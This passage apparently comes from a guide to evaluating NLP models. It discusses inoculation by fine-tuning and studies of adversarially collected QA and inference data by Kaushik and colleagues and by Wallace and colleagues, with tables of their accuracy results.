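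A model may fail because its training data contained few examples of a certain kind, or because models of its type have trouble learning the skill. To distinguish these causes, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained a model further on a small number of the difficult examples, then tested it on new difficult examples and on the original test.

| Result after a little extra training | Likely explanation |
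|---|---|
| Does well on both tests | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Neither score changes | This type of model has trouble with the task |
| Original score falls | The two sets conflict, or one contains artifacts |

They tried this on automatically altered examples with models from 2016 to 2018. After training on just 100 examples of the *and false is not true* test described earlier, one model recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost, so the cause was probably a gap in its training data. Training did not help with misspelled words, even for a version of the model that read words letter by letter.

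A set of arithmetic problems shows how the method can mislead. One model caught up completely after training on 100 examples, but its score on the original test fell. It had almost certainly not learned arithmetic. Three simple rules could answer over 80% of the set, partly because hypotheses containing *more than* or *less than* were nearly always neutral. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar trade-off in reasoning about tables. Training RoBERTa on 100 to 300 edited examples raised its scores on edited items but lowered them on the original tests.

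Failures found by people are more varied than these altered examples, and researchers have studied them on a larger scale. Kaushik and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which every group had the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and the same basic pay. Workers wrote five questions for each passage, and those with a model to beat earned a bonus for each question that fooled it. The researchers then built three training sets from the BERT group's and the ordinary group's questions, each with about 11,300 questions and matched for the number of questions per passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

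| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Questions written against BiDAF | 46.3% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |

Training on adversarial questions improved the model's results on other adversarial questions but worsened them on most ordinary tests. With BERT in place of RoBERTa, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on nine of twelve outside datasets. DROP was an exception, probably because its creators had also collected questions that a model got wrong, and because the testers had written more questions that needed arithmetic. RoBERTa's weakness on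 DROP therefore came at least partly from a gap in its training data.

Training on a random sample of attempts usually worked better than training on only the questions that fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may affect the data more than succeeding does. This is another reason to keep the questions the model answered correctly.

### One round or twenty

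Kaushik and colleagues' testers faced the same model throughout. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens when organisers keep updating the model and collecting new failures. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages from old books. Crowdworkers wrote sentences that a passage either did or did not entail, in 20 rounds of 550 sentences. One group had no model to beat, another faced the same RoBERTa throughout, and a third faced a RoBERTa that the researchers retrained after every round. Eight researchers wrote 1,000 test sentences about the same passages without a model in the loop.

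For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. By the twentieth round, the model trained on sentences from the third group was ahead, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences. People scored 93.2%. The table compares the three sets and includes the results of training ALBERT, a different model that scored 69.1% before this training.

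| | No model | Same model throughout | Model retrained each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Accuracy without seeing the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| ALBERT's accuracy on the experts' test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

To count two-word sequences, the researchers reduced the sets to equal size. The adversarial sentences were more varied and had weaker artifacts. These results partly address Bowman and Dahl's concern that selecting for failures makes a dataset less diverse, but not the unfair rankings. Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

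The two studies seem to contradict each other because they tested different things. Wallace and colleagues' main test used the same ten passages as the training data, with hundreds of training sentences for each. Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage and tested their models on other datasets. When Wallace and colleagues tested on two outside datasets, all three training methods did about equally well, and no better than the original model. So the many rounds helped the model with those ten passages, but there is no evidence that they made it better at inference in general.

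The number of rounds also matters, since ordinary data gave better results in the early rounds of the longer study too. Retraining the target model can't be the whole explanation, because by the twentieth round even sentences written against an unchanging model gave better results than ordinary ones. The studies also used different tasks, and the experts had deliberately made their test challenging. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run many rounds on many passages and test the model on passages it had never seen.

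Testers who use retraining to diagnose a weakness should keep some whole starting passages, as well as some individual questions, out of the retraining data. If the model improves only on new questions about familiar passages, it may have learned just those passages. If it also improves on unfamiliar passages and keeps its score on ordinary tests, the original failures probably came from a gap in its training data.

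Outsiders often can't retrain a closed chat model. As a rough substitute, they can put a few solved examples in the prompt, then ask new questions of the same kind. If the model now succeeds, it probably already had the skill but had misunderstood the task or didn't apply the skill without examples. Continued failure is harder to interpret, because a few examples may teach a model much less than training would.
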